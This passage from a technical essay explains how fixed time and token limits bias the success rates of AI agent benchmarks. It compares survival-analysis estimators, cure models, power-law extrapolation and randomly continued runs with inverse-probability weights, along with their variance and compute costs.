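In the same figures, runs with the Claude Code harness range from 38.3 to 42.8, and runs with Codex range from 36.1 to 38.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the time limit alone can't explain Claude Code's lead. However, the ranges ignore random error, and the two harnesses may not have run the same models.

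An evaluator can narrow the bounds with fairly weak assumptions. If a quarter of the timeouts in the worked example were waiting for a tool that would never reply, those runs were certain to fail, and the upper bound drops from 0.80 to 0.72. If the evaluator instead assumes that stopped runs would succeed no more often than finished ones, p can't exceed the success rate among finished runs, which is 0.71. This second assumption seems reasonable for a whole benchmark, where failed runs tend to be longer, but riskier for a single task, where successes may take longer.

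### A survival curve for eight runs

Survival analysis deals with censored data, so it is a natural place to look for a correction. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs still going at each time. The table below shows eight invented runs of one task with a limit of 100 minutes.

| Run | Length (min) | How it ended | Runs going just before | Share still going after | Success rate, wrong answers treated as censored | Success rate, Aalen–Johansen |
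|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Correct answer | 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 20 | Correct answer | 7 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 40 | Wrong answer | 6 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 45 | Wrong answer | 5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 60 | Correct answer | 4 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 90 | Correct answer | 3 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 7 and 8 | 100 | Stopped by the limit | 2 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

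Each time a run ends on its own, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the curve by the share of active runs that continue. The curve is at 7/8 after run 1 and 7/8 × 6/7 after run 2. A censored run counts as active until it is stopped, and its removal doesn't lower the curve. The method is useful when runs stop at different times. If a server crash had interrupted run 3, the method would have used the five runs that continued to represent it.

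When every run has the same time limit, none is cut off before that limit, so there is nothing to correct. The Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of runs still going, and it ends at 100 minutes with a quarter of them unfinished. Adding more runs doesn't extend the curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has 84,540 runs, but its curves still end at step 20, when more than 80% of the agents have not yet claimed their reward.

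### Wrong answers are not censored runs

To get a success curve, an evaluator might treat every run without a success as censored, including runs 3 and 4. This gives an estimated success rate of 0.625, although only four of the eight runs succeeded (sixth column of the table). At 60 minutes, one of the four runs still in progress succeeds, so the share without a success falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × 3/4, or 0.5625. At 90 minutes it falls by another third, to 0.375.

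The calculation is wrong because runs 3 and 4 ended with wrong answers and could no longer succeed. It would be correct if a crash had stopped them, because they might still have succeeded. Statisticians call an event like a wrong answer a competing outcome (or competing risk) because it prevents the outcome of interest.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator handles it by counting both kinds of ending when it works out how many runs are still going:

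success rate by time t = sum over successes up to t of (share of runs still going just before) × (1 / number still going just before).

Run 5 adds 0.5 × 1/4 and run 6 adds 0.375 × 1/3, or 0.125 each. The total is 0.50, or four out of eight. With a common limit, the estimator always equals the ordinary score p_b.

In the worked example, treating wrong answers as censored inflates the score only a little at 100 minutes, from 0.48 to 0.51. At 1,000 minutes it gives 0.73 when the correct figure is 0.58, and at 10,000 minutes it gives 0.85. Longer limits make this estimate worse because the method assumes an agent that has already failed could still succeed later.

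In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) model language models' attempts at competition mathematics questions using the three outcomes in the title. They asked one model several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032, and a third was still testing primes when it reached the limit of 4,096. Across ten model configurations, the weaker ones mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones more often ran out of tokens. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in how much a higher limit could help them. A single fitted model can predict success at any limit up to 4,096 tokens, but the paper doesn't model higher limits.

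The robot benchmark *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) makes the same distinction in another way. A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the benchmark records how long each successful placement takes. Arkhangelskiy treats a timeout as censored, since the robot was still working. If the robot loses an item outside the bins or triggers a safety stop, he records the time to success as infinite, so the failed attempt stays in the count permanently as one that hasn't succeeded. On the eight runs above, this method also gives 0.50.

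The two methods can give different estimates when runs stop at different times. If a crash had stopped run 5 after 50 minutes, the Aalen–Johansen estimate would be 0.42 and the infinite-time estimate would be 0.40. The infinite-time method keeps failed runs in the count permanently but drops interrupted runs, so failures gradually get too much weight.

*PhAIL*'s success curves level off below 1. Arkhangelskiy points out that the remaining gap combines lost items, safety stops and timeouts, so it can't be read as the rate of permanent failure, and curves can level off at the same height for very different reasons. The curves are more useful for comparing robots within the time limit. A test on whole curves reliably separated two of the models, GR00T and ACT, with 25 attempts per object, while comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds was still unreliable with 30 attempts per object.

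### Models in which some runs never succeed

To estimate p itself, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are cured and will never relapse, and they use cure models to estimate how many. For agents the name is unfortunate, because the "cured" runs are the ones that never succeed. The model is

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t).

Here S(t) is the share of all runs that have not succeeded by time t, and S_u(t) is the same share among runs that will eventually succeed. The evaluator chooses a family of curves for S_u, such as log-normal, and fits the curve and p together.

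*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh et al., 2026) explains that this works only if the study lasts longer than the longest possible time to the event. Otherwise, cured patients can't be told apart from those who will relapse after it ends. The tutorial cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival differed from later ones, sometimes meaningfully and in no predictable direction. In the worked example, successful runs have no maximum length, so no time limit meets the condition exactly.

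Researchers have developed checks for whether a study is nearly long enough. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend one that divides S_u by S at the end of the study, with a ratio below 0.05 counting as a pass. At 100 minutes in the worked example, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.52, or 0.38. It falls below 0.05 at about 43 hours, when 1.2 points of bias remain. A weakness of the check is that the evaluator doesn't know S_u and has to take it from the fitted model.

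Agent evaluators usually check instead whether success levels off before the limit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave models enough tokens for success to level off, which for most models happened far below the limit. Such a plateau suggests that the token limit did not lower the scores, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a second limit, such as a cap on turns, can also produce one.

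### Extrapolating a power law

Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018), in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes*, offer a way to correct studies that end too soon. They assume only that the tail follows a power law, without specifying the rest of the curve. Each doubling of the limit then adds less than the previous one by a constant factor R, so all the gains still to come form a geometric series:

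p ≈ p_b + (gain from the last doubling) / (R − 1).

In the worked example, the success rate is 0.284 at 25 minutes, 0.406 at 50 and 0.480 at 100. The last two doublings added 0.121 and 0.075, so their ratio, R, is 1.62. The estimated share of runs that would succeed after 100 minutes is 0.075 / (1.62 − 1), or 0.12, which brings the corrected success rate to 0.60. This matches the true rate exactly, although no run lasted longer than 100 minutes.

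The correction needs a lot of data. With 100 runs, its typical error is about 0.19, which is larger than the bias of 0.12 that it removes. In roughly one experiment in six, the last doubling would add at least as many successes as the one before, and the formula would give no usable answer. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is 0.06 and the correction is worthwhile, provided that the tail is a power law.

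Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom exclude distributions with exponential and similar tails. These include the log-normal, a serious candidate for the distribution of agent run lengths. The formula also fails if R is 1, meaning that every doubling adds the same amount, which is roughly what AISI found on its hacking tasks.

The choice of tail can matter enormously. The three curves below are identical up to 100 minutes, where they all have the same slope.

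| Assumption about the tail after 100 minutes | Success rate at 200 min | At 1,000 min | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.53 |
| Power law with α = 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.576 | 0.60 |
| Same gain from every doubling | 0.538 | 0.673 | 0.80 |

The third curve cannot rise above 0.80 because the other 20% of runs have already failed. It reaches that level after about 75 hours.

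Even doubling the limit wouldn't show which curve is right. The exponential and the power law differ by 0.6 points at 200 minutes, which is less than the typical error of 0.7 points in the gain measured with 1,000 runs. An evaluator who chose the exponential would get an S_u / S of about 0.04 at 200 minutes, which would pass the check. If the power law is the true curve, 7 points of bias would remain.

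### Forecasts from cheaper runs

Short-range forecasts can be very accurate. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) let five models work for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked the best score so far. The researchers averaged each model's scores over all tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 6.5 hours. For every model, the curve predicted the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below one point out of 100.

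This is limited evidence that p can be estimated. The forecast covers less than a doubling of the time, and in the table above, even the three very different tails stay within 2 points of one another over a doubling. *EdgeBench* also fitted four kinds of S-curve to its full data, and they fit about equally well, with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points. But one of them approaches its ceiling as a power law and another much faster, so the ceiling remains uncertain. The curves also describe an average of best-so-far scores, which is different from the probability that a single run succeeds.

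To estimate time horizons, AISI fits a logistic curve to success rates that it describes as "token-censored". This seems to mean that only successes within the token limit count, even if the run continued. The fit penalizes extreme slopes. The curve extrapolates to tasks longer than those AISI tested, but at the same token limit. Despite the term "censored", the method doesn't estimate what the stopped runs would have done with more tokens.

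In July 2026, AISI listed as an open question whether runs at low limits can predict results at high limits, and said it was developing methods to make such predictions. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as compute increases.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, have a partial answer. They fit each task separately. On a single task, the number of tokens needed for success varies little on a logarithmic scale, so the success curve is a fairly steep S. Averaging many tasks with different requirements produces the smooth, steady rise seen on whole benchmarks. (This is further evidence that much of the long tail comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.)

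Their Bayesian fits could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.8 billion in total. Even if the 20 runs were per task, the shorter runs would use at most about 2.1 billion.

Estimating p for either model is harder than telling the two apart, though. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and they conclude that evaluators will need to keep raising their limits. With a limit of 1 million tokens, a model may fail every attempt both at a task that typically takes it 10 million and at one it can never solve, and a curve fitted to the other tasks can't reliably distinguish the two.

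Some of that extra running can take little compute, because only the stopped runs are in doubt. Under the three tails in the worked example, 15%, 30% or 60% of stopped runs would succeed by 1,000 minutes. Continuing 50 of them that long would estimate the share with a typical error of about 6 points, enough to rule out at least one of the tails and probably two. The evaluator could choose at random which runs to continue and weight the results accordingly. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) does this to predict how many steps an agent will need.

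## How can a random limit give an unbiased estimate?

An evaluator can estimate how many stopped runs would have succeeded by letting a random sample of the runs that reach the limit continue. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example makes 100 runs with a limit of 100 minutes, but lets a random quarter of the runs that reach it continue until they end. On average, 32 runs reach the limit, 8 of them continue and 3 of those succeed. Each of these 3 successes counts four times, because it represents itself and three stopped runs.

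| What happens to the run | Average number of runs | Score per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within 100 minutes | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Fails within 100 minutes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops at 100 minutes | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues and succeeds | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Continues and fails | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs | 100 | | 60 |

The average score is 60/100, which equals p, even though three-quarters of the runs that reached 100 minutes were stopped there. The estimate from one batch of 100 runs can be far from p. With 48 early successes, one success among the continued runs gives an estimate of 0.52, and five give 0.68. These errors average out over many batches. Unlike the power-law correction, this method needs no assumption about the tail, because the evaluator watches some of the long runs finish.

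### A different limit for each run

Tossing a coin at 100 minutes is one way to draw a random limit C. In this case, C is 100 minutes for three-quarters of the runs, and the rest have no limit. The continuation probability G(t) = P(C ≥ t) is the chance that the evaluator sees the end of a run of length t. Here, G(t) is 1 up to 100 minutes and 1/4 after that.

Any other distribution of limits works the same way. Each run gets its own C, and its score is

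X = 1/G(T) if the run succeeds and T ≤ C, and X = 0 otherwise.

The estimate of p is the average of X over all runs. To see why it is unbiased, take a run that would succeed after T minutes if nobody stopped it. The evaluator sees this success with probability G(T) and then scores it 1/G(T), so the expected score is

G(T) × 1/G(T) + (1 − G(T)) × 0 = 1.

A run that would never succeed scores 0 whatever its limit. The expected score is therefore 1 for the proportion p of runs that would eventually succeed and 0 for the rest, so the average is p. The evaluator doesn't need to know how any stopped run would have ended.

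Limits can also vary smoothly. Suppose that every run gets at least 100 minutes and that G(t) = √(100/t) after that. To draw such a limit, the evaluator picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets C = 100/U² minutes. Half of the runs then have a limit above 400 minutes and a tenth have one above 10,000. A success after 400 minutes counts twice, and one after 2,500 minutes counts five times. (How quickly G should fall is a question of cost and variance.)

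The weight depends on the length of the run, not on the limit. A run that succeeds after 400 minutes under a 900-minute limit scores 2, because half of all limits would have been long enough. Using 1/G(900) instead would score it 3 and make the estimate too high.

### What can go wrong

The proof requires G to be positive at every length where a success can occur. If the evaluator stops every run by 1,000 minutes, no weight can account for the successes that would take longer, and the estimate averages 0.576.

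The prefix property must hold too, so the agent must not learn its limit. The agent from earlier works twice as fast but loses 5% of its successes when it knows it has 100 minutes. If it learns at the start of each run whether that run will stop at 100 minutes, the estimate averages about 0.61. This is higher than its true success rate at either pace, which is 0.60 when it takes its time and 0.57 when it hurries, because the estimate adds the early successes of the hurried runs to the late successes of the slow ones.

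The limit must also be independent of how the run would turn out. If the evaluator continues the eight timed-out runs that look most promising and six of them succeed, counting each success four times gives an estimate of 0.72.

An evaluator can still favour promising runs by giving them a higher chance of continuing and a correspondingly lower weight. *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator* (McLeish, 2010) shows that the chance of continuing may depend on everything observed so far. Suppose 16 of the 32 timeouts look promising and include 10 of the 12 that would succeed. The evaluator continues each promising run with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/8. On average, the promising group yields 5 successes, each counted twice, and the other group yields 0.25 successes, each counted eight times. The expected total is again 12. If the evaluator judges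 the runs poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, provided the chances are fixed before the coin toss and none of them is zero.

### Interviews and survey weights

Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1940s, because people who don't answer a questionnaire may differ from those who do. Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) proposed mailing questionnaires to many people and then sending interviewers to a random sample of those who didn't reply. If 600 of 1,000 people reply and interviewers visit 100 of the other 400, each interview counts four times. Interviews cost more than letters, just as long runs cost more than short ones. Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how to divide the survey between letters and interviews at the lowest cost.

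Their estimate is unbiased only if everyone in the second sample answers. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, published by Statistics Canada, calls this assumption unrealistic today, because people and businesses have become more reluctant to respond. Evaluators face the same problem if a server crashes during a continued run, or if they give up waiting for it to finish after two days.

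*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* describes a survey in two states where only 27% and 39% of people replied. The researchers drew a second random sample of 1,300 non-respondents, each representing almost 90 people. More than 90% of them answered, partly because they got money and a shorter questionnaire. Those changes are a reasonable compromise in a survey of facts, but an evaluator can't do the equivalent. Giving continued runs a faster machine or an encouraging message would show how often agents succeed with that help, not how the stopped runs would have ended.

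Statistical agencies still use random follow-up. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone calls to a random part of the sample and adjusted the weights.

Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule in 1952. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) explains that each unit in a sample gets a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being included. The estimate is unbiased if these chances are known and none is zero. *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* (Strief and Meeden) describes the weight as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents.

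For agents, the units are successful runs, and G(T) is the chance that a given one is included. A survey designer usually knows these chances before collecting any answers, whereas an evaluator can calculate G(T) only once a run ends and T is known. This delay doesn't matter, because runs that don't end before their limit need no weight.

### Russian roulette with neutrons

Physicists developed a similar method to simulate particles. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, credit both the idea and its name, Russian roulette, to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. When a simulated particle enters a region where it is unlikely to affect the answer, the program randomly decides whether to stop following it. If the program continues, it gives the particle a higher weight to make up for the chance that it would have stopped.

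Kahn and Mann illustrate the saving with two dice that must total three. If the first die shows three or more, the second throw is pointless, and skipping it saves a third of all throws on average. An evaluator can likewise stop a run without bias if it is certain to fail, for example because it is waiting for a tool that will never reply. Random continuation is for runs whose outcome is still uncertain.

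They also describe the opposite method, splitting, in which the program copies a promising particle several times and divides its weight among the copies. An evaluator who can copy a paused run could do the same.

*A Sample Problem for Variance Reduction in MCNP* (Booth, 1985) compares roulette with a fixed cutoff. MCNP is a Los Alamos program that simulates neutrons and photons. In the sample problem, neutrons travel through 180 cm of concrete towards a detector. To save time, the program can drop every neutron whose energy falls below a set level. With this cutoff, it simulated 13,968 neutrons in about the time it had previously needed for 3,919.

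The cutoff was harmless here because the detector ignored neutrons with so little energy. But Booth warns that if a cutoff removes neutrons that might have counted, the answer will be too low, while the apparent error shrinks towards zero as the number of neutrons grows. A fixed time limit has the same effect on agent runs. Booth recommends considering roulette, which is always unbiased. Roulette usually increases the variance per neutron but takes less time, so the program can simulate more neutrons.

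The evaluator can apply roulette more than once during a run. If the evaluator tosses a fair coin at 100, 400 and 1,600 minutes and continues the run only on heads, a success between 100 and 400 minutes counts twice, one between 400 and 1,600 minutes counts four times, and a later one counts eight times.

### A sum of differences

McLeish found a more general form of this method while working on numerical calculations that approach the right answer but never reach it. Suppose Y_0, Y_1, Y_2 and so on are better and better approximations, and their averages approach the quantity we want. We draw a random stopping level N, compute the approximations up to Y_N, and add up the weighted improvements:

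Z = Y_0 + sum over n from 1 to N of (Y_n − Y_(n−1)) / P(N ≥ n).

Each difference enters the sum with probability P(N ≥ n) and is divided by the same probability, so on average it contributes its full value. The differences then cancel in a chain. Y_0 + (Y_1 − Y_0) is Y_1, adding (Y_2 − Y_1) gives Y_2, and so on up to the limit. (This requires an average that can be taken term by term, which holds if the differences shrink fast enough compared with the chance of reaching them.)

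Rhee and Glynn developed the same idea independently in *A New Approach to Unbiased Estimation for SDE's* (2012). They applied it to equations that describe randomly changing quantities such as share prices. A computer can only simulate these in small time steps, and every step size leaves some bias. They trace the random stopping point to work by Glynn in 1983 and by Fox and Glynn in 1989. Their fuller account, *Unbiased Estimation with Square Root Convergence for SDE Models* (2015), also identifies the best distribution for N.

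For agents, Y_n can be the score of a run at successive checkpoints, such as 100, 400 and 1,600 minutes. If the score is 0 until the run succeeds and 1 afterwards, a successful run has only one nonzero difference. For example, a run that succeeds after 900 minutes has the scores 0, 0 and 1. With the coin tosses described above, it reaches 900 minutes with probability 1/4, so Z is 1 / (1/4) = 4 if the evaluator sees it succeed and 0 otherwise. The value 4 is equal to 1/G(T).

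The sum also works if the evaluator grades unfinished work, but then the differences can be negative. Suppose the agent's code is correct at 100 minutes, broken at 400, and correct again when the run ends at 1,500, so the scores are 1, 0 and 1. If the run stops at 100 minutes, which has a probability of 1/2, the estimate is 1. If it stops at 400 minutes, which has a probability of 1/4, the estimate is 1 − 1/(1/2) = −1. If it continues to the end, which also has a probability of 1/4, the estimate is 1 − 2 + 1/(1/4) = 3. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the run's final score.

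Grading unfinished work can still help by making the estimate less variable. If the code is correct at 100 minutes and stays correct, the estimate is 1 no matter when the run stops. Without grading at the checkpoints, the estimate for a similar run that ends after 900 minutes would be 0 three times out of four and 4 otherwise.

The number of runs must not depend on how precise the results look. In their experiments, Rhee and Glynn added samples until the estimated error was small enough, and they point out that this rule brings back some bias. In the worked example, only 3% of runs are continued successes, so more than half of all batches of 20 runs contain none (0.97^20 = 0.54). These batches average about 0.49, and they look more precise than the others because every score in them is 0 or 1. An evaluator who stops as soon as the error looks small will therefore stop too often on a low estimate.

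*Unbiased Estimators and Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Vihola, 2015) shows that spreading the random draws evenly keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers its variance. If 32 runs time out, an evaluator could continue exactly eight, chosen at random, instead of giving each run a separate one-in-four chance, which might continue five or eleven. Hansen and Hurwitz's follow-up sample also has a fixed size.

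Vihola also mentions a use in machine learning. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each based on an estimated gradient, which shows how to reduce the error fastest. If the exact gradient takes too long to compute, a randomly stopped sum can give an unbiased estimate of it. The closest use with agents is probably the method by Lotan, Feldman and Romano mentioned earlier, though it predicts how many steps an agent needs rather than its success rate.

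### Estimates above 1

A success that counts four times can push an estimated success rate above 1. Of the eight runs in the survival table, four succeeded within 100 minutes, two failed and two timed out. If run 7 would have succeeded with more time and run 8 would have failed, the true share of successes is 5/8, or 0.625. The evaluator continues each timed-out run with probability 1/4.

| Runs continued | Probability | Weighted estimate | Estimate with normalised weights |
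|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9/16 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Only run 7 | 3/16 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Only run 8 | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1/16 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.636 |

The weighted estimate equals the true share, 0.625, on average but never in any one case. If run 8 would also have succeeded, the true share would be 0.75, and continuing both runs would give an estimate of (4 + 4 + 4)/8 = 1.5.

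Any unbiased formula can give estimates below 0 or above 1. Suppose an agent never succeeds within 100 minutes but always succeeds later, so p is 1. If the evaluator happens to continue none of its runs past 100 minutes, the data look exactly like those from an agent that never succeeds. For that second agent, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative must always be 0, because it must average 0. It must therefore also be 0 for the first agent whenever no run continues, so it can average 1 only if it is sometimes above 1.

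Jacob and Thiery (2015) prove in *On Nonnegative Unbiased Estimators* that no general method can turn unbiased estimates of a positive number into unbiased estimates that are never negative, if all we know about the original estimates is that they are unbiased. They compare two sources of data that nearly always produce the same values, but one of them very occasionally produces an extreme value that lowers its average. To be unbiased for both, the method would have to give a hugely negative answer in those rare cases.

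Jacob and Thiery note an exception for sums of differences in which each approximation is at least as large as the one before. Pass/fail scores at completion meet this condition because a finished success stays a success. The weighted estimate can therefore exceed 1 but can't fall below 0. Scores for unfinished work can go down, which is how the run with broken code got an estimate of −1.

Rounding an estimate of 1.5 down to 1 would bring back some bias. If both runs would have succeeded, the average would fall from 0.75 to 0.72. With only a few runs per task, estimates above 1 will be common for some tasks, so the evaluator should average over the whole benchmark before rounding anything down.

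Normalising the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The evaluator gives every finished run, including failures, the weight 1/G(T), and divides the total weight of the successes by the total weight of all finished runs. If only run 7 continues, this gives (4 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.80, instead of 1.00. In the table, the typical error falls from 0.22 to 0.13, though the estimate is now slightly too high on average.

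This bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs in the worked example, it is only about 0.002, but normalising also helps only slightly, reducing the typical error from 0.077 to 0.072. A more serious problem is that the total leaves out runs that never end. If 5% of runs hang forever, the normalised estimate approaches 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, as the number of runs grows. The weighted estimate without normalisation still averages 0.60.

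### Choosing a finite target

Few evaluators can continue every run until it ends, because some runs never do. An evaluator can instead choose a longest limit L, such as 1,000 minutes, and stop every remaining run there. The proof still works for successes up to L, so the estimate is unbiased for p_L, the success rate within L. It is still too low as an estimate of p.

In the worked example, the evaluator would take the runs that time out at 100 minutes and continue a quarter of them to 1,000 minutes. On average, 2.4 of the 8 continued runs succeed by then, 4 fail and 1.6 are still running. The estimate averages (48 + 4 × 2.4)/100, or 0.576, the same as if every run had a fixed limit of 1,000 minutes.

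The weighted data also give the bounds from the previous section. The 1.6 unfinished runs count four times as well, so an estimated 6.4% of all runs last longer than 1,000 minutes, and the highest possible p is 6.4 percentage points above the estimate.

A finite target also solves the problem with normalised weights. The evaluator can treat a run that reaches L as a failure at L with weight 1/G(L), so runs that never end now enter the total. No success can have a weight above 1/G(L), which is four in this example. The evaluator can also use the same runs to estimate p_t for any earlier time t by counting only successes up to t, which gives an estimate of the whole success curve up to L.

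Booth similarly advises using a time cutoff for particles only when the latest time of interest comes before the cutoff. A buyer with a deadline can set L to that deadline without losing anything. For a safety evaluator, L should be at least as long as a determined attacker could let the agent run. The evaluator should publish L with the score, because the estimate is unbiased only for success within that limit.

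## What do random limits cost in variance, compute and waiting time?

A random limit removes the bias by giving a few long successes a lot of weight, which makes the estimate noisier. It also lets some runs continue far beyond the usual limit. Making the continuation probability G(t) fall faster shortens the runs but adds more noise, and if the tail of completion times is heavy enough, no choice of G(t) keeps both the variance and the expected running time finite.

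### Variance and compute per run

A run that would succeed after T minutes scores 1/G(T) with probability G(T) and 0 otherwise, so its squared score averages 1/G(T). If S is 1 for a run that would succeed and 0 for any other, the variance of one run's score is

variance = E[S/G(T)] − p².

Averaging over n runs divides this variance by n. If nobody ever stops a run, G is 1 everywhere and the formula gives p − p², the usual variance of a success rate.

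A run uses compute at time t only if it has not ended by itself and its limit has not stopped it. The limit is independent of the run, so the probability of this is P(T > t) × G(t), and

average compute per run = ∫ P(T > t) G(t) dt.

The smooth random limit from the previous section gives every run at least 100 minutes, after which G(t) falls as (t/100)^(−1/2). In the worked example, early successes contribute 0.48 to E[S/G(T)]. Late successes make up 12% of runs and have an average 1/G(T) of 3.5, so they contribute 0.42. The variance is 0.90 − 0.36 = 0.54, compared with 0.25 for a fixed limit of 100 minutes. The average run takes 217 minutes, compared with 58 under the fixed limit.

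Letting every run finish would take infinite compute on average, because α is below 1. Suppose we instead use a random limit for which G falls like t^(−β). The average compute is then finite if α + β is above 1. The variance is finite if β is below α, since otherwise the weights grow faster than late successes become rare. Both can be finite only if α is above 1/2, and in the example β has to lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

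| β | Variance per run | Average minutes per run | Agent time for a typical error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 377 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 217 | 780 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 164 | 1,050 hours |
| 0.7 | infinite | 138 | no finite amount |

The single coin toss at 100 minutes has the same problem as the first row. It lets a quarter of the runs that reach 100 minutes continue until they end, so the variance is finite but the average compute is infinite. Some of the exponents that Gomes and colleagues fitted to constraint solvers, such as 0.36, are too low for any random limit to keep both finite.

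Rhee and Glynn have a similar condition for their sums of differences. In Vihola's version, the variance is finite if E[(Y_(n−1) − Y)²] / P(N ≥ n), summed over all checkpoints, is finite. For pass/fail runs, Y is the final result, and (Y_(n−1) − Y)² is 1 if the run succeeds after checkpoint n − 1 and 0 otherwise. Each term is therefore the probability that a run succeeds after that checkpoint, divided by the probability that the evaluator keeps watching beyond it.

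The compute condition also has a counterpart: the share of runs that succeed between two checkpoints must fall faster than the compute per interval grows. If each checkpoint is twice as late as the one before, that share falls by a factor of 2^α each time. The compute needed to follow every remaining run through the interval rises by a factor of 2^(1−α), because the interval is twice as long but fewer runs are left. Random levels therefore work when α is above 1/2, as before.

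Failed runs use compute but don't add to the variance, and their durations can have a different tail exponent from those of successful runs. If failed runs have the heavier tail, the two exponents have to add up to more than 1 for the variance and expected compute to both be finite.

Runs that never end have an exponent of 0, the extreme case, so if any occur, successful runs need an exponent above 1. The worked example would fail this test if even 5% of its runs never ended. Under the random limit above, each of those runs would take 532 minutes on average with a cap of 1,000 minutes, and 1,900 minutes with a cap of 10,000. The average keeps growing with the square root of the cap, so an evaluator who can't detect such runs needs a finite longest limit L.

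### The best continuation probability

Raising G(t) at some time t lowers the variance and increases the compute. Let s(t) be the share of all runs that succeed per minute at time t, and let λ be the extra variance that the evaluator would accept to save one minute per run. The best G(t) minimises

s(t)/G(t) + λ × P(T > t) × G(t).

Setting the derivative with respect to G(t) to zero gives

G(t) = √( s(t) / (λ × P(T > t)) ),

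or 1 wherever this would exceed 1. The ratio s(t)/P(T > t) is the rate of success among runs still going, so the evaluator should continue runs in proportion to the square root of that rate. (G can't rise again once it has fallen, so the formula needs adjusting if the rate recovers later.)

In the worked example, the rate is 0.26/t per minute from 37 minutes on, so the best G falls like t^(−1/2). The best G falls this way for any α if successes and failures have the same tail exponent. If some runs never end, the rate falls faster, and the best G falls like t^(−(1+α)/2).

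*Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Discounted Cost* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2018) derives the same shape for simulations that add up a cost over an endless future. The best G stays at 1 up to some point, the guaranteed minimum, and then follows a square root. Minimising the product of variance and compute always gives a guaranteed minimum above zero. For the worked example it is about 125 minutes, but starting the decline at 100 minutes makes the product only 0.2% larger.

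The evaluator can also use a stepped version of the t^(−1/2) curve, by continuing the coin tosses from the previous section at every further fourfold increase in time. The stepped version needs 7% more agent time than the smooth one for the same precision.

A bigger difficulty is that the best G depends on how often runs succeed late, which is what the evaluator is using the random limit to find out. *Optimal distributions for randomized unbiased estimators with an infinite horizon* (2023), which discusses the same problem for sums of differences, notes that the best distribution generally has no simple formula, and that the quantities it depends on take much longer to estimate at high levels than at low ones. In the table above, choosing β = 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 uses about 30% more agent time. Too large a β is the more dangerous mistake, because the variance can become infinite while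 the runs still look short. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where stopping most sums after a few terms saves time but puts large weights on the rare long ones.

### Which limit has the smaller error?

The agent time needed to reach a given variance is proportional to the variance per run multiplied by the average minutes per run. *Simulating Discounted Costs* (Fox and Glynn, 1989) uses the reciprocal of this product as its measure of efficiency. The product is 117 for the random limit and 14.4 for the fixed limit of 100 minutes. The random limit therefore needs about eight times as much agent time to reach the same variance, but unlike the fixed limit, it has no bias.

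With M minutes of agent time in total, the mean squared errors are

fixed limit of 100 minutes: 0.12² + 14.4/M

random limit: 117/M.

The fixed and random limits have equal error when M is about 7,200 minutes (120 hours), which is enough for 124 runs with the fixed limit or 33 with the random one. Below 120 hours, the fixed limit has the smaller error despite its bias of 12 points.

Longer fixed limits are also an alternative to the random limit. A fixed limit of 1,000 minutes has a bias of −0.024 and takes 164 minutes per run, which gives a product of 40. The next table shows each method's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error).

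| Total agent time | Fixed, 100 min | Fixed, 1,000 min | Random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.313 |
| 120 hours | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.128 |
| 500 hours | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
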